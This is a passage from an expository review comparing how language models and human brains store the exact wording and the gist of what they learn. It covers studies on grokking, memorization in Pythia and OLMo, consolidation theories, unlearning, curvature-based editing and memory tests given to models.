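A model that knows the grammar needs one bit for the position of the U word, and then has to choose among only ten words at each position:

1 + 6 × log₂ 10 = 20.93 bits

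If a model needs fewer than 20.93 bits to encode the sentences it trained on, it must have learned something about those particular sentences. This baseline is exact, unlike the reference models used for ordinary text.

In all three models, the loss on training sentences and new sentences fell together toward 20.93 bits, so the models were learning the categories from the start. The smallest model stayed close to that baseline for the rest of the million training steps. In the medium-sized model, the loss later fell below the baseline on training sentences and rose above it on new ones, and in the largest model this gap grew much wider. By the end, the largest model gave almost every training sentence a higher probability than a new one, although both were equally grammatical.

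The design of the language makes this order likely. Learning the grammar lowers the loss by 14.51 bits per sentence. Knowing which sentences were in the training data can lower it by only one more bit on average, because they make up exactly half of all grammatical sentences. A language with weaker rules and more arbitrary facts could produce a different order.

The differences between the three models also fit Morris and colleagues' account of capacity. Recording which half of the 100,000 combinations appeared in training takes about 100,000 bits. The layer sizes imply roughly 2,000, 30,000 and 200,000 weights, so at 3.6 bits per weight the models could hold about 7,000, 110,000 and 720,000 bits. The smallest model had far too little room to store the combinations, the medium-sized one had barely enough, and the largest had plenty. This calculation is rough, but it suggests the two studies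 agree that after long training, a model stores its data if it has room to spare and otherwise keeps relying on rules. Wang and colleagues also found that a model can learn the rules well before it fills up.

Their other experiment shows how later storage can damage a rule by breaking up a category into separate memories of its members. In a second artificial language, M words are always followed by N words, and P words by Q words. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Wang and colleagues drew a line from the average position of the M words to that of the P words and gave the model points along it that matched no real word. By step 300, the largest model in this experiment treated points near the M end as M words and predicted an N word next. By step 76,000, this pattern had weakened, and eventually the model no longer predicted an N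 word even at the exact center of the M words. It still usually predicted one after real M words, though less reliably than before.

This damage came from an extreme amount of training. By step 300, the model had trained on the 8,000 sentences fewer than three times, and by step 76,000, about 600 times. Developers normally train large language models on most texts only once or a few times. Wang and colleagues also trained without weight decay, a common technique that keeps shrinking the weights during training. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the amount of data their model needed to generalize, compared with most other techniques they tried. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can learn rules first, but weaker evidence that commercial models lose them later.

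### A race between two solutions

Wang's models learned the rule before they stored the examples, while Power's did the reverse. Both studies followed individual models over time. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, attribute this kind of difference to whether a model is faster at generalizing or memorizing. They timed how long small models took to solve new division problems, and how long models of the same size took to learn an equal amount of data with random answers, which can only be memorized. If generalizing is faster, the model generalizes without delay, even if it has enough capacity to memorize everything. It stores the answers first and finds the rule later if memorizing is faster.

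Larger models tended to memorize first. Song and Ye found that memorization time depends on f, the fraction of a model's capacity that the data would fill:

passes needed to memorize ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.11f)

Data that would fill half of a model's capacity take about 3,100 passes to memorize, and data that would fill a tenth take only 37. As the models grew, memorization time fell faster than generalization time, until memorizing became the faster of the two. The fitted formulas also predicted that for primes above about 168, which provide more problems to learn from, no model would grok consistently, whatever its size. This was true for the larger primes tested, 197 and 199. But the models had only two layers and learned one kind of arithmetic, and the point where the two times crossed only approximately matched the start of grokking.

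The race also helps explain Wang's result. Every sentence in the artificial language provides evidence about the categories, and learning even part of the grammar improves the model's predictions. In modular division, a partly learned rule is probably much less useful, so the model has time to store answers before it learns the rule. The amount of data matters too. When Power and colleagues trained on a larger share of the possible problems, accuracy on training and new problems tended to rise together. In another of their tasks, near the smallest share from which the model could still generalize, removing 1% of the training data increased the training time needed to generalize by 40–50%.

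### What happens in ordinary pretraining

Eichin and colleagues studied the Pythia models, which were trained on real text, and focused on the one with a billion weights. They chose 32 recited texts (many copies), 32 recollected texts (few copies) and two matching control groups of 32 texts each that the finished model hadn't memorized. They excluded code and repetitive sequences, then measured the model's loss on every text at saved points during training.

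The model predicted the recited texts better than the controls by step 256 and the recollected texts by step 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, its top prediction was correct for more than 80% of tokens in the memorized texts, almost twice the rate for the controls. It would still have failed the 32-token test on many of them, since 80% accuracy means about six wrong tokens out of 32. Its score on BLiMP, a basic grammar test in which a model must distinguish acceptable sentences from almost identical unacceptable ones, leveled off between steps 5,000 and 10,000. Much of the memorization therefore happened while the model was still learning basic grammar, and possibly before.

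This doesn't fit the idea that a model uses up its capacity storing text before it starts to generalize, though that could still happen very early in training. Each training step covered about 2 million tokens, so by step 1,000 the model had processed 2 billion. At 3.6 bits per weight, it had less than 2 bits of capacity for each of those tokens. In a large training run, the data exceed the model's capacity almost immediately, so comparing the two can't explain much about the rest of training.

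To find out why some texts stay in the weights, Eichin and colleagues broke down the effect of each update on a text:

change in loss = −(sensitivity × size of update × alignment)

Sensitivity is how strongly the text's loss responds to changes in the weights. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction that would lower the loss on that text. The update improves the model's prediction of the text if alignment is positive, worsens it if alignment is negative, and makes no difference if alignment is zero.

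The alignment between a text and an update from training on that text averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for recited texts, about 0.25 for recollected texts and about 0.18 for the controls. The alignment between each text and updates from the rest of the training data became negative at around step 256 for recited texts and kept falling, while for recollected texts it stayed near zero. The proposed explanation is that other training keeps overwriting the recited texts, so the model must be trained on them repeatedly, whereas recollected texts happen to use directions in the weights that other training hardly changes.

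The controls also stayed near zero, so overwriting can't be why the model failed to memorize the controls that appeared many times. Overwriting may explain why a model needs repetition to keep a text, but not why it memorized one text and not another with as many copies. The recollected texts may also have had near-copies, which Eichin and colleagues didn't count. Their method simulates the updates and leaves out one component of the real ones, so small differences in alignment deserve some caution.

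Other abilities may develop much later than basic grammar. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports that in a model with 7 billion weights, generalization can emerge well after memorization. Its evidence is that the routes training examples take through the model grow more similar and consistent over time.

A model that has started to generalize does not always continue to do so. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave versions of OLMo 3 saved during training arithmetic problems whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that does the subtraction answers 8, but one that follows the pattern answers 4. On such problems, the model with 32 billion weights was 81% correct after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its accuracy on ordinary benchmarks was steady throughout.

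Wen and colleagues suggest that general methods compete for limited capacity with shallow ones that the model learned earlier, and that recent training data determine which the model uses. They showed that a single further training step hardly changes the results, but they haven't established what causes the swings. Because of these swings, a test at one point in training can give a badly misleading picture of whether a model has learned to generalize. The swings are not evidence that the model stored and then forgot particular passages, because continuing a sequence in the prompt is different from recalling a training text.

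### Why storing can improve predictions

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that the best possible predictor often has to store individual cases, so storage is not always a sign that a model lacks data or has trained for too long. Real data have a long tail, meaning that a few kinds of case are common and many are rare, so a large collection will contain many kinds of case exactly once.

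Suppose a model learns from 10,000 photographs of birds to say whether the bird can fly. One photograph shows a kakapo, a flightless parrot. All the other parrots in the collection can fly, so no general pattern gives the right answer, and the model has to store the label "flightless" for this one bird. Now suppose that 100 kinds of bird appear only once each, and that the model would get each of them wrong without its stored label. Forty of them will each make up one in 10,000 future photographs, and the other 60 will each make up one in 10 million. Storing the 40 more common birds' labels prevents errors on 0.4% of future photographs, while storing the other 60 prevents errors on 0.0006%. But the model can't distinguish the two groups after seeing each bird once, so storing all 100 labels works best.

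Feldman turns this into a bound on the error of any learning method:

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of single cases the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a kind of case, given that it appeared exactly once in the training data. If kinds seen once are likely to come up again, τ₁ is large and ignoring them adds more errors. One of his examples has 50,000 kinds of case and 50,000 training examples, with each kind's frequency inversely proportional to its rank. About 17% of the training examples are the only ones of their kind. A method that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible method, which would be about 15% with ten equally common labels.

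According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), experiments with image classification and language tasks support the theory, although memorizing can reduce accuracy if many labels are wrong. However, the theory is about labels. A model can remember that the kakapo is flightless without storing a photograph of one, so Feldman's argument doesn't explain why a language model should be able to recite a page.

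In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) prove that for some prediction tasks, any method with close to the lowest possible error must retain nearly all the information in many of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task. One of their tasks works like a medical questionnaire with 20 yes-or-no questions, where a certain disease fixes the answers to five and the other 15 vary at random. One patient's answers don't show which five the disease fixes, so a model has to keep all 20. After ten patients with the disease, an irrelevant answer has only a 1 in 512 chance of having been the same every time, so the model can safely discard almost all of the 15.

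In this example, the model can form an abstraction only because it has seen several cases and can find what they share. With only one case, it has to keep the details. This is bad for privacy, because the records a model most needs to keep in full are those of unusual people. But the proof assumes that the different groups in the data are unrelated. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this is a major simplification for language, where even a text on a very rare subject shares its grammar and most of its words with texts on common subjects. They expect a weaker version of the result to hold without the assumption. The proof also doesn't establish whether anyone could extract the information from the weights, but in their experiments with artificial data, simple attacks recovered such single examples from small neural networks.

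Storage can also help a model learn a rule. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on ordinary text mixed with examples of two invented tasks. In one, 100 tokens have a hidden order, and the model has to compare two of them. The researchers tested the models on pairs they had never seen, so a high score required learning the order, not just memorizing answers. Only the larger models learned the tasks that appeared rarely in training.

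Huang and colleagues also varied the timing of the examples while keeping their total number the same. They delivered the examples either one per batch or in groups separated by as many as 100 batches, and longer gaps led to worse results. In a simpler system built to study the cause, small models learned a little from each group of rare examples and then lost it while training on common ones, whereas larger models kept enough to build on when the next group arrived. Measurements in the OLMo models were consistent with this. Updates from ordinary text interfered with the rare task in a model with 20 million weights but hardly at all in one with a billion.

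These experiments used invented tasks and fairly small models, but the result agrees with two others. In *Hubble*, larger models needed fewer copies to memorize a planted text, and Eichin and colleagues found that later training overwrites memorized texts less in larger Pythia models. The result also suggests that memorization, usually seen as the opposite of understanding, can contribute to it. A large model may find a rare rule because it retains scattered examples long enough to connect them.

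### Which conditions matter

The best-supported factor is the amount of training data relative to the model's capacity. Experiments on web text, artificial grammar and arithmetic all suggest that spare capacity makes lasting storage possible, though it doesn't prevent a model from learning an easy rule first. The randomized experiments in *Hubble* show that repeating the same wording favors storage. Training on many different examples of a rule helps a model generalize.

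A model can't predict a rare case from a general pattern if it has seen no similar examples, so a model that gets the case right must have stored something about it. But the model has few chances to store a rare case and plenty of time to forget it, which is why model size matters so much for rare material. Whether longer training makes a model generalize depends on the task. With longer training, Power's models eventually learned a rule, while Wang's largest models lost one they had already learned.

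### Gist before exact recall in images

None of these experiments tracks gist in the strict sense, which is the meaning of one particular item. The grammar in Wang's experiment applies to a whole language, and BLiMP tests knowledge of English. The closest evidence comes from images. In *From Gist to Verbatim*, Saglietti, Giammanco and colleagues (2026) used Stable Diffusion 2.1, which generates pictures from text descriptions. They kept its weights fixed and trained a small set of additional numbers, usually eight lists of 1,024, to make it reproduce a single picture.

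Early in this training, the program produced pictures in the target's style. Next it produced the right subject, but with different poses, clothing and lighting each time. By step 2,500 it generated the target picture itself, whatever random noise it started from. Across 30 pictures of animals, vehicles and faces, the measured difference in content fell halfway to its final value about 21 times sooner than the measured difference in appearance.

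Saglietti and colleagues trained 30 separate memories, each on one picture of a different person, and used them to identify the same people in new pictures. Accuracy peaked at about 80% in the intermediate stage, then fell toward chance as the memories became exact.

This order depends on what the model has already learned. Stable Diffusion had learned from captioned pictures what faces and cars look like, so a small adjustment was enough for it to produce the right kind of subject. Most of the targets were also images it had generated itself. For images very unlike its usual output, the gist stage shrank or disappeared. Language models start pretraining without such knowledge, so the result may apply better to fine-tuning a model on a new document than to the start of pretraining.

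According to fuzzy-trace theory, people form verbatim and gist traces in parallel. Eichin found that models learn the wording of some texts and the grammar of a whole language over the same thousands of training steps. Results at that scale can't show whether a model stores the wording and meaning of one sentence at the same time. Saglietti's results do concern memories of single items, but the model acquires the gist first and the exact detail only after many more updates on the same picture.

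People and models differ more clearly in what happens to gist as exact memory improves. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that repetition strengthens both kinds of memory, and a person who learns a poem by heart usually still knows what it is about. In Saglietti's experiment, and in Wang's larger models after hundreds of passes through the data, more general knowledge declined as exact memory improved.

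## Are wording and meaning held separately, in brains and in models?

Saglietti's and Wang's models probably lost general knowledge because it depended on the same parameters as their exact memory. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people store the two in separate traces. The theory covers what people store as well as how they behave, so evidence from inside the brain can help test it. Similar evidence from inside models can show whether they also store the two separately.

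If wording and meaning are held in separate records, damage should be able to destroy either one and spare the other. For example, one injury might take away the wording of the sentence about Maria but leave the knowledge that her milk went sour, while another might leave someone able to recite the sentence without knowing what happened to the milk. If only one of these patterns ever occurs, wording and meaning may belong to a single system in which one depends on the other.

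### A fast store and a slow one

A patient known as HM had surgery that removed large parts of his hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and some surrounding tissue. Afterwards he had great difficulty remembering new events, and he had lost his memory of the weeks and months before the surgery, but his intellect and older memories seemed intact. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) explained this pattern with an influential theory that the brain has one system that learns quickly and another that learns slowly.

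According to the theory, the hippocampus records an event immediately and then reinstates it many times in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Each time, the connections in the neocortex change a little, until the neocortex can support the memory alone. This process, called consolidation, can take 15 years or more in people.

McClelland and his coauthors found a reason for the neocortex's slow learning by studying artificial neural networks, the predecessors of today's language models. These networks discover what many items have in common if they learn about each one gradually, mixed with the others. A network that learned everything about penguins in one burst could disrupt connections that it also uses for robins and sparrows. The hippocampus can record facts about penguins immediately and pass them to the neocortex a little at a time, in between facts about other birds.

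Damage to the hippocampus impairs memory for both wording and meaning, which doesn't fit the idea that the hippocampus holds verbatim memory and the neocortex holds gist. People with this damage have trouble with new facts as well as with arbitrary pairs of words. They can still learn structure that many items share. After studying examples of an artificial grammar, they judge as accurately as other people whether a new item follows it. The damage therefore affects memory for both the wording and the gist of the sentence about Maria, but largely spares the ability to learn from many cases that milk spoils.

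Animal experiments also count against the simplest version of two parallel records, in which the brain stores every memory twice from the start, in a hippocampal form that fades quickly and another form that fades slowly. McClelland and colleagues cite experiments in which rats learned to prefer a food or to fear a place. Rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of learning performed at chance, while rats that lost it later did much better. If the slow-fading form had been there from the start, rats without a hippocampus should have done best just after learning, when that form had faded least. The memory must have changed its form or location after learning.

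At least for these tasks, this rules out a gist trace that is complete outside the hippocampus from the start. It doesn't refute fuzzy-trace theory, because the verbatim and gist traces could both begin in the hippocampus, and a rat's fear of a cage has no wording.

### Which memories reach the neocortex

Some memories seem to depend on the hippocampus permanently, which the 1995 theory doesn't explain. According to multiple trace theory, reviewed in *The mysteries of remote memory*, a detailed version of an event stays in the hippocampus while a schematic version, with the gist but fewer details, develops in the neocortex. The two versions coexist, and either can dominate when a person remembers the event. Of the main theories of the brain, this is the closest to fuzzy-trace theory, except that the schematic version grows out of the detailed one over time instead of forming alongside it.

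Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023), in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, instead argue that a memory should move to the neocortex only as far as this improves predictions about new situations. In their model, a "teacher" (the environment) produces examples, a "notebook" (the hippocampus) stores each one immediately, and a "student" (the neocortex) learns from the notebook's replays. The examples mix a real relationship with noise, so if the student keeps learning until it reproduces every example exactly, it learns the noise too.

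A simplified calculation shows why it can be best to stop early. Suppose the student has to learn a quantity whose true value is 1, and the notebook holds one noisy memory of it. If the student copies a fraction c of the remembered value, its average squared error is

error = (1 − c)² + c²/S

where S is the signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the predictable part relative to the noise. The first term is the cost of learning too little, and the second is the cost of learning noise. The error is lowest when c = S/(S + 1). Without noise, the student should copy the whole memory. With S = 4 it should copy 80%, and with S = 0.05 only about 5%.

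Sun and colleagues simulated a student with 100 inputs and 100 stored memories at the same three levels of noise. Without noise, more consolidation always improved the student's predictions. At S = 4, consolidation improved them up to a point and then made them worse. When the examples were mostly noise, almost any consolidation made them worse. The notebook could still recall the examples in every case, so the whole system could both remember and generalize.

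Sun and colleagues give the example of a girl who spends a day at a lake with her father. Her neocortex should learn that birds swim and that fresh strawberries taste sweet, since both will be true on other days. Her father's shirt matched the strawberries only by coincidence, so that memory should stay in the hippocampus. The theory can explain why hippocampal damage sometimes destroys mainly recent memories and sometimes destroys old and new ones equally. Predictable memories survive if they have had time to move to the neocortex, but unpredictable ones never move, so they are lost whatever their age. However, nobody yet knows how to measure the predictability of a real experience, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their account of past experiments rests on plausible assumptions that may be wrong.

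Predictable information can be very specific. The fact that Paris is the capital of France is arbitrary, but it is true every time it comes up, so under the theory it belongs in the neocortex. By the same reasoning, the exact words of a national anthem should be stored there, while the gist of what happened to Maria's milk one night might stay in the hippocampus. The theory divides information by how predictable it is, so both wording and meaning can be stored in either place.

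Brain imaging gives some support to the idea that detail and gist are held in separate parts of the brain, but it hasn't settled which parts. Dandolo and Schwabe (2018), in *Time-dependent memory transformation along the hippocampal anterior–posterior axis*, found that activity at the front of the hippocampus went with detailed memory and declined over time, while patterns at the back became more gist-like and did not decline. *Time-dependent memory transformation in hippocampus and neocortex is semantic in nature* describes a rival account that predicts the reverse. That account is based on rodent place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot. In the region that corresponds to the front of the human hippocampus, these cells respond to larger areas, which could make the front better suited to broad, abstract memories.

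Other imaging studies compare the recall of single events with general knowledge. According to *Concurrent representations of reinstated and transformed memories and their modulation by reward*, remembering an event brings back some of the brain activity from that event, whereas the activity patterns for generalized memories don't match any single event. This is good evidence that a memory of last Sunday's picnic differs from knowledge of how picnics work, but not that the picnic's gist is separate from its details.

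### Rebuilding a memory from its gist

According to several recent theories, people don't keep a full copy of an event. *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* (Spens and Burgess, 2024) suggests that replay from the hippocampus trains a generative network in the neocortex, which learns to produce typical scenes. In this model, when a person sees an unfamiliar animal in a forest, the hippocampus needs to record the forest only as a concept, because the network can generate an ordinary forest. It records the animal in sensory detail because the network couldn't have predicted it. To recall the scene, the brain generates a forest and adds the animal.

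Storing fewer details saves space but makes the recalled scene more typical than the real one. Spens and Burgess used this effect to simulate the DRM illusion. They trained a network on simple stories to learn which words tend to occur together, then had the system store DRM lists in compressed form. Like people, it often recalled the related word missing from the list, especially when the list was longer. The same compressed record produced both the studied words and the false one.

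The model also fits semantic dementia, in which people lose general knowledge and remember recent events better than remote ones. Hippocampal amnesia shows roughly the reverse pattern, so there is a good case for two systems that damage can affect separately. But these conditions separate recent events from long-established knowledge, and neither removes the wording of an event while sparing its gist.

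*Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (Spens and Burgess, 2026) presents a newer version in which the language model Mistral 7B stands for the neocortex. The model of the hippocampus stores each short story as a single list of numbers that captures its gist, plus the phrases that were hardest for the language model to predict from that gist. One story describes a girl's trip to an aquarium, and the surprising detail is that she took a nap on the way. When the language model rebuilt the story, it added that her favorite part was the shark tank, although the original did not mention one. Storing the full text made recall more accurate but took more space.

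To simulate consolidation, the researchers trained the language model on 500 stories that it had reconstructed, this time from the gist alone. In one story, Jane oversleeps and arrives an hour late on the first day of a new job. Before this training, the model guessed that traffic had delayed her. Afterwards it correctly answered that she overslept, although its retelling added that she struggled to find the office. This is gist in the strict sense because it concerns a specific event, and it shows that a language model's weights can hold the gist of a single story without its exact wording.

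*GENESIS*, a model by D'Alessandro, D'Amato and colleagues (2026), makes episodic memory depend even more on general knowledge. Every experience passes through a cortical network before the hippocampus stores it, and recall passes through the same network again. The researchers trained the model on pictures of colored digits. When the cortical network had plenty of capacity, the system recalled each picture almost perfectly. When the network had very little capacity, the system recalled different red fives as the same typical red five.

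D'Alessandro and colleagues also cite evidence that children can generalize before they form detailed memories of events. This seems to conflict with fuzzy-trace theory's claim that gist memory matures later than verbatim memory. The two claims may be compatible, however, because noticing what several objects share is a different ability from noticing that a word list is about trees.

These simulations show how a brain could produce human errors, but a simulation of colored digits is very different from a brain. They still weaken one argument for independent traces, because a single system can produce both accurate recall and gist-based errors. The surprising details that the 2026 model stores also contain much less than a verbatim trace would. For example, "She took a nap on the way" can reproduce the aquarium story only if the gist and the language model supply the rest.

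### Text planted in a model

Some researchers hoped that language models keep memorized text in a few dedicated weights, which a developer could delete without harming anything else. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) tested this idea by continuing to train partly trained Pythia models on data with new passages planted in it. Control models continued from the same point on almost identical data without the passages, so any difference between the two came from the planted text.

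One exposure was not enough for a model to memorize a passage. After the researchers planted a passage once in a batch of 128 texts, the 6.9-billion-weight model could reproduce at most about 12 tokens in a row. Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024, in which each text has even less influence. The researchers also examined rare passages that Pythia seemed to have memorized. More than half followed a template whose variable parts were usually in the prompt, and most of the others were variants of more common text or continued an obvious pattern. Like Dentan, the researchers conclude that memorization from a single exposure is probably an illusion, at least for models of this size.

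With repetition, models did memorize the passages, and models further along in their training memorized longer stretches. They usually memorized less when the researchers randomly shuffled a passage's tokens. This suggests that exact recall builds on general language ability, since a model that already predicts English has less left to store when the passage is in English. If models only attached an arbitrary label to each text, they would memorize both versions equally well.

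Measurements inside the models are consistent with this. The control models, which had never trained on the planted passages, could still predict about a quarter of the memorized tokens. For the other tokens, Huang and colleagues copied internal activity from a model that had memorized a passage into the control model as it processed the same prompt. This could make the control model produce the next one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four. In most parts of the model, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the control model's own weights did the final processing. The share was lower for a few of the early layers, which probably hold some of the passage-specific information.

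The researchers also tested which memorized tokens depended on the prompt by replacing the activity at individual prompt tokens with activity from unrelated text. Many did not depend on it. For example, a closing parenthesis depended on the opening one, and the object of a verb depended on the verb. They found no single internal state that held an entire memorized sequence, and suggest that the model stores part of a passage and fills in the rest as it would in any other text.

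If this is right, deleting a passage should be hard. Unlearning methods aim to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain text. Huang and colleagues tested three of them on GPT-Neo 125M, a small model that could continue a 50-token prompt with 50 memorized tokens. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict the passage badly, sparse fine-tuning changes only a small share of the weights, and neuron pruning switches off selected units. The table shows how many of the 50 memorized tokens the model still reproduced, on average.

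| Method | Original prompt | Prompt from a shifted position | Prompt with similar words swapped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

After gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the altered prompts raised the share of passages the model reproduced in full from 22% to 56%. Neuron pruning was more resistant to these prompts but often left the model producing repetitive text. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the researchers tried about 1,000 altered prompts per passage and counted the best result. Still, if a method had deleted the passage, none of those prompts should have recovered it.

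### Meaning as a cue for wording

Swapping in similar words still triggered the memorized text, so the trigger can't be only the exact form of the prompt. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* provides stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, then gave them descriptions of scenes from books that were not in the fine-tuning data. The models responded with exact text from those books, including passages of more than 460 consecutive words. The researchers excluded matches that the descriptions could have supplied. The models could not have inferred hundreds of exact words from a description of the plot, so the wording must already have been in the weights, and a description of its meaning was enough to retrieve it.

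The models reproduced as much as 85–90% of a book, but this headline figure counts every match of at least five words, pooled over 100 attempts at each scene. In the larger set of tests, about 77% of the matching text came in runs of five to nine words, and less than 6% in runs of 50 words or more. Even so, GPT-4o without the fine-tuning matched only about 7% of the text on the same measure. Runs of at least 50 words from the fine-tuned GPT-4o covered nearly 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, which chance can't explain.

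The models sometimes reproduced text from a different part of the book than the one described. This happened with 40% of GPT-4o's runs of text longer than 20 words, 21% of Gemini's and 14% of DeepSeek's. The wrong passages tended to resemble the right ones in meaning, and were 4.4 times more likely than chance to be among the tenth of the book most similar to the description. One passage from Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different descriptions.

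People who accept "maple" after studying "oak" are also misled by similar meaning, but they accept a word they hadn't studied, whereas the models retrieved real text from the wrong place. In fuzzy-trace theory, cues that match only the meaning mainly retrieve gist, but in the models they retrieved wording very precisely.

Liu and colleagues conclude that models store text as a network of associations in meaning. Their evidence shows that meaning can lead a model to wording, but not that the two are stored as a single record. A library catalog also leads from a subject to a book, although the catalog and the book are separate. The close agreement between the three models on which passages they had memorized doesn't show a single record either, and probably reflects similar training data.

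### Removing what few texts use

The best evidence that memorized text is at least partly separate comes from an experiment on the shape of the loss. In Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, researchers at the company Goodfire asked how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. Near a low point,

rise in loss ≈ ½ × h × d²

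where d is the distance the weights move in some direction and h is the curvature in that direction. When h is large, a small move does a lot of damage. A memorized passage usually has high curvature in some directions, because a slight change can make the model lose its place.

Averaging over many texts reverses the pattern. Suppose one direction matters for only one text out of 1,000, with a curvature of 100 for that text and zero for the others, so its average curvature is 0.1. Another direction matters a little for every text, with a curvature of 2 for each, so its average is 2. The direction that matters only for the memorized text is therefore flatter on average. To find weights used for only a few texts, one can look for directions with low average curvature.

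Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature of OLMo 2 7B from about 20 million tokens of text. They split some weights in three of the model's 32 layers into components, kept the high-curvature components that made up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. The method doesn't need a list of passages to remove, though the researchers used memorized passages to choose which layers to edit.

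Before the edit, the model could complete practically all of the memorized passages and historical quotations in the test sets. Afterwards it completed 3.4% of the passages and 16.1% of the quotations. Other abilities survived to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source in the context | 93–99% |
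| Factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
| Math | 66–74% |
| Completing memorized text | 3–16% |

The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 19.0 to 22.8. Curvature may not be essential to the result. A simpler edit, which removed the components that contribute least to the weights themselves, left the model completing 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations. In a smaller model with a billion weights, however, the curvature method suppressed quotations better than the simpler edit did.

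The damage to math was surprisingly specific. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote exactly the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It may have lost stored sums or precise machinery for addition that is rarely needed for other text. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Among facts, accuracy fell most on the rarest kinds. It fell by 78% for the names of companies' chief executives but hardly changed for countries' largest cities.

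An experiment with images gives a clearer example of partial separation. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier on pictures of which 10% had random, usually wrong, labels. The classifier could learn a wrong label only by storing it, since nothing in a picture of a dog suggests "teapot". A similar edit cut the share of these labels it reproduced from 82% to 3.5% and raised the share of the same pictures it labeled correctly from 10.5% to 66.5%. It also became more accurate on new pictures. The classifier therefore already had the general knowledge needed to recognize many of the mislabeled pictures, even while it was reproducing their stored labels.

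### Separable by degree

Huang and colleagues conclude that exact recall is intertwined with general ability, while Merullo and colleagues conclude that the two can be disentangled. Both can be right if reciting a passage requires general language ability plus some information about that passage. Removing that information stops the recitation but leaves much of the general ability in place, whereas removing the general ability would probably stop the recitation too. With independent records of wording and meaning, it should be possible to lose either one and keep the other, so this one-way separation is weaker than the separation proposed for people in fuzzy-trace theory.

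Even the separation that Merullo found is a matter of degree. In one layer, the half of the components with the lowest curvature responded only 23% more strongly to memorized text than to other text. The model uses both sets of components for both kinds of text, so the edit reduces its reliance on some of its weights rather than emptying a separate store. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have fully removed any memories, and they expect memorized text to resurface after further training. When they tried prompts from shifted positions, the edited model was better than Huang's at not reciting memorized text, but the average length of its exact matches still doubled, from 6.6 tokens to 13.3.

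In the accounts of Merullo and colleagues and Sun and colleagues, the division depends on how widely a piece of information applies, not on whether it is wording or meaning. A model can state the name of a company's chief executive in many different sentences, yet the edit damaged that knowledge along with its memory for quotations. Both groups use the capital of France as an example of knowledge that is specific without being tied to one wording. The gist of the sentence about Maria applies to a single night, so it would probably belong with the sentence's wording rather than with the knowledge that milk spoils.

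A better test for models would ask an edited model questions that can be answered only from passages it can no longer recite. If the model could still answer what Maria had left on the counter, its gist memory would have survived the loss of the wording. The language model that learned why Jane was late shows that such gist can exist in the weights. But it was trained only on inexact retellings, never on Jane's original story, so it doesn't show whether gist survives when the wording is lost.

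## How do people and models compare on the same memory tests?

Language models can take many of the memory tests that psychologists give to people. Most studies that give models these tests put the word list or story in the prompt, so they test how a model uses its context. Training a model on a text and then testing it without the text allows a fairer comparison with people, because it tests what the model has stored in its weights.

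### Sentences learned in the weights

Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, trained 19 models, with 125 million to 13 billion weights, on sentences from blog posts too recent to be in the models' earlier training data. Each model went through 600 sentences one, two or three times. Orhan chose 600 to match Roger Shepard's 1967 experiment on people.

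He then paired each study sentence with a foil and counted the study sentence as recognized if the model gave it a lower loss than the foil. Some foils were unrelated sentences from the same blogs, which a model could reject even if it had kept only the gist of what it studied. Others were paraphrases of the study sentence, or copies that replaced one word with a synonym, such as "obligation" with "duty". A model could reject these only if it had kept some of the wording.

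After one exposure, almost all the models were highly accurate with every kind of foil, although paraphrases and synonyms were harder than unrelated sentences. After two exposures, every model was nearly perfect. Orhan compared the models with Shepard's participants only on unrelated foils, where all the models did better than the people.

People find it much harder to reject a foil that differs by one word. Kuhbandner's readers, who also chose between two versions, were right only about 60% of the time immediately after reading. The gap is large, but the conditions favored the models. The readers weren't trying to learn the words, whereas Orhan tuned the learning rate and batch size for the best possible memory, using about 20,000 training runs.

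In the synonym test, Orhan always trained the models on the blogger's own sentence and used a version altered by an OpenAI model as the foil. If a model already assigned a higher probability to "no obligation to give" than to "no duty to give", it would have passed that trial without any training on the sentence. Kuhbandner avoided this problem by having half his readers read each version. For paraphrases, the bias may favor the foil, because sentences written by a language model tend to be predictable, so the paraphrase results are probably safer evidence of memory for wording.

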